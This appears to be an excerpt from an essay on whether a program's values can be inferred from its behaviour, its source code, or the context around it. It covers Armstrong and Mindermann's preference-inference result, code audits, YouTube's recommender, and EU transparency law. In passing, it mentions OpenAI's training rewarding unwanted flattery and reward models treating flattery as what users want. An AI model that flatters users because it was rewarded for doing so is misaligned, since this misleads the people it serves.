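Even a complete and correct account of what someone does in every situation leaves open what they want, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which scores each possible action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those scores into behaviour. A pair explains the observed behaviour $\pi$ if

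$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose a woman can choose between A and B every day and always takes A. At least three pairs explain this.

| Explanation | Reward for A | Reward for B | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants A and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| She wants B and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| She wants nothing and follows a rule | 0 | 0 | Ignores the rewards and takes A |

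All three explanations predict that she will take A tomorrow, so watching her for longer can't tell them apart. Any reward function fits her choices if the planner ignores it. But someone who wanted to help her should bring her more of A if the first explanation is right and hide it from her if the second is.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that would produce the explanation. By that measure, wanting B and choosing badly is about as simple as wanting A and choosing well, because it only adds two minus signs. The crude explanations in the table are also easy to construct for any behaviour, however complicated. A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases has to include much more, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate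 more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that a search for the simplest explanation would pass over the realistic one.

The conjecture is open to doubt. If wishes and biases produce the behaviour, a realistic account of them could contain a great deal of information and still be the shortest way to generate it. Similar reasoning would seem to count against physics, since a bare list of everything that happens could replace the laws of nature. But the point about minus signs still holds. A physicist loses nothing by choosing either of two theories that make identical predictions, whereas a helper who gets the sign wrong will work against the person.

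### What source code adds

Klenk argued that different intentions can lead to the same design. Source code might seem to get round the problem, because it shows the steps behind the behaviour and not only the result. Armstrong and Mindermann test this with a poker player, Alice, who must either call, meaning match Bob's bet, or fold. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as if his were better. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and trusts the odds. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and trusts his confidence. If she wants money, her program might be:

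```
p_win = estimate_from_cards(my_cards, board)
if p_win > 0.5: call()
else: fold()
```

If she wants Bob to win, it might be:

```
p_win = estimate_from_behaviour(bob)
if p_win < 0.5: call()
else: fold()
```

A reader can tell these apart at a glance, which nobody could do from Alice's move. But as the paper points out, the reader is trusting the names to be accurate. If the programmer had written `x` for `p_win` and `f` for the function that computes it, the reader would have to find out whether `x` was the chance of winning or of losing, perhaps by running `f` on hands with known results.

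Even if the tests confirm that `x` is the chance of winning, a program that calls when `x` is above 0.5 could come from someone who wanted to lose and reversed the inequality. If Hillingdon's code had put households with *more* than ten years of residence in Band D, nearly everyone would have called it a bug. They would have been relying on knowledge that isn't in the code, namely that councils like to reward long-standing residents and that programmers often confuse `<` and `>`.

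Readers can work out which reactions X's ranking formula rewards by looking at its weights and how the program sorts the posts. The minus sign on reports is a penalty only because the program puts the highest scores first. If X multiplied all the weights by −1 and put the lowest scores first, users would see the same feed. Readers can't tell from the code whether the company is pleased with the result. OpenAI's training, for instance, rewarded flattery that the company didn't want.

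### Assumptions about competence

Inferring what an agent wants requires a belief about what it is likely to want or how well it chooses, which observation alone can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. A common one is that people choose partly at random but pick better options more often. One version uses the formula that reward models apply to raters' choices, in which the chance of choosing one option over another depends only on the difference between their values.

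This rules out the perverse explanation, because it implies that anyone who chooses A more often than B values A more. But people make the same mistake repeatedly. A smoker who wants to quit but buys a packet every morning would appear to value smoking highly, and each further purchase would make that wrong conclusion look more certain. Reward models have the same weakness. If users press thumbs-up for flattery against their own better judgement, the formula treats flattery as what they want.

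Some researchers have modelled particular weaknesses, such as impatience, and estimated them together with a person's preferences. Others start with the formula and let the assumed way of choosing adapt to the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this second approach a promising first try.

A follow-up essay, *Learning human preferences*, imagines an observer who has an agent's entire algorithm, drawn as connected, unlabelled modules. The observer could label one module "beliefs" and another "preferences", or swap the labels, without changing how the algorithm works. It helps to assume that new evidence changes beliefs quickly and preferences slowly, and to use everyday knowledge, such as that a red face and shouting usually mean anger. It is unknown whether a few such assumptions would be enough. The essay says that beliefs, preferences and biases may be so tangled that even many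 examples couldn't separate them. In the comments, a reader asked what happens if no part of the program corresponds to preferences, and the essay's author agreed that preferences are a way people interpret a system.

### Reading the code and what surrounds it

Researchers who want to know about a program's values therefore have reason to collect evidence from outside it. In a 2017 article, *Thinking Critically About and Researching Algorithms*, the geographer Rob Kitchin listed six approaches:

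- reading the code
- writing similar code and reflecting on the choices this involves
- reverse engineering, which means working out the rules from inputs and outputs
- interviewing or observing the programmers
- studying the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines around the program
- studying what the program does in the world

Researchers who audit algorithms seldom manage to read the code. According to Bekavac and Mayer, a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had inspected source code directly. In that audit, Weber and Kosterich examined 59 open-source mobile news apps and showed how the routines that filter, sort and rank stories contained editorial decisions. The makers of these apps had chosen to publish their code, so the findings may not apply to apps whose code is kept secret.

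In critical code studies, scholars read code closely, as they would a literary text. They also read the programmers' comments, documentation and blog posts, which often give the code's purpose and sometimes contain complaints about it. *Tracing “Toxicity” Through Code* (2023) examines a demonstration from Google and its sister company Jigsaw that compares two programs for detecting "toxic" comments. The paper traces the word "toxicity" back through the layers of software to a dataset of more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. About 4,000 paid workers had judged whether the comments contained a personal attack or harassment. Someone who read only the top layer would see a program that classed comments as toxic or not, and could easily suppose that "toxic" also covered lies or racist generalisations.

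The method is slow, works best when every layer is public, and depends on the reader's judgement about what matters. The same study accuses the programmers of concentrating on technical means and losing sight of moral ends. But purely technical code is weak evidence of what its programmers cared about, since they may have discussed morals in meetings and left them out of the files.

### Encircling YouTube

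In *Mapping Value(s) in AI*, Rieder, Gordon and Sileno (2023) examine YouTube's recommendation system, whose code outsiders can't read. They borrow a technique called encircling from researchers who study secretive security agencies. It means studying something hidden from several angles, using whatever material is available.

They work inwards through three layers, starting with the knowledge that engineers in a field share. Many recommender systems, for example, follow a 1994 design based on the idea that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again, which lets a program recommend a video without any information about its content. The next layer is the company's situation, including its business model, the law and its publications. The innermost is the working system, which researchers can observe from outside.

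Three papers by YouTube's engineers, from 2010, 2016 and 2019, show how the stated aims of its recommendation system changed. The 2010 paper mentioned privacy, diversity and helping users understand why they were seeing a video. Privacy and explaining recommendations later disappeared as aims, and diversity was gone by 2016. That year, the engineers preferred watch time to clicks as a measure, partly to counter misleading titles. The 2019 paper distinguished engagement, such as clicking on a video, from satisfaction, such as liking it.

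A copy of the code from 2019 might have shown both measures, but probably not that the engineers had turned against clicks because of misleading titles. The absence of the word "diversity" from the later papers doesn't prove that the engineers had stopped caring about it. Those papers dealt with narrower technical problems, as Rieder and colleagues note, and the engineers might have had no occasion to mention it. Rieder and colleagues argue that even with the source code, much would remain to explain, including the reasons for design decisions and how a system behaves once millions of people use it.

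Behavioural audits study the working system more directly, inferring what it does from its inputs and outputs. Researchers may set up fake accounts, for instance, or ask volunteers to share what they see. Bekavac and Mayer point out that these methods can show how a system behaves but not why. Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, add that most audits look for bias and miss values that are harder to count, such as contestability, which means that people can challenge a decision. An auditor who ran Rotterdam's fraud program many times would still not learn whether a resident could appeal.

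### Asking why the rule is there

People can sometimes follow how a rule works without knowing why it exists. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) calls such rules nonintuitive, as opposed to inscrutable rules, which nobody can follow. CNAF's old formula, for example, raised the scores of people who had last emailed the office three or four months earlier. One might guess that people stop writing when they have something to hide, but Selbst and Barocas warn that such explanations can feel coherent and still be wrong. People may also reject a sound pattern because it seems odd.

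They therefore want developers to keep records of how they made a system. These should cover what the program predicts, the data and features its makers considered, the options they rejected, and the reasons. The records should also explain how people use the results. For example, three lenders could use identical code to calculate the chance that a borrower will default. One might automatically reject everyone with a chance above 50%, while a local credit union might ask a loan officer to decide every case between 40% and 60%. A predatory lender might use the predictions to find vulnerable people who would accept a higher rate.

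Public bodies could publish these records as impact statements, with a draft for public comment. Companies might keep theirs private unless a lawsuit or an audit required access.

The obvious weakness of these records is that the makers write them. A note written before any dispute is better evidence of their motivating reasons than what Hillingdon's lettings manager told a court, but makers who expect the public to read it may give only reasons that sound respectable. Makers can also overlook value judgements in good faith. Standard forms for describing datasets and models have a section for ethical considerations. But according to research that Yurrita and colleagues cite, technical staff struggle to recognise what an ethical issue is, so they may leave the section empty because they didn't notice one.

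### What EU law lets people ask for

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some rights to information about online platforms, as Bekavac and Mayer explain. Platforms must describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of the feed that isn't based on profiling. Regulators can require these large platforms to explain the design and logic of their recommender systems.

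Researchers who pass a formal vetting process can request non-public data from the large platforms if they need it to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or to children. The Act neither lists source code as something they may request nor excludes it, so a researcher could ask for code but could not count on getting it.

The Digital Services Act doesn't cover a welfare office's fraud score or a hospital's list of patients. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, covers some systems of that kind. It gives national authorities, but not researchers, a right to obtain the source code of systems it classes as high-risk. The authorities must need the code to check compliance, and tests and the maker's own data and documents must first have proved insufficient.
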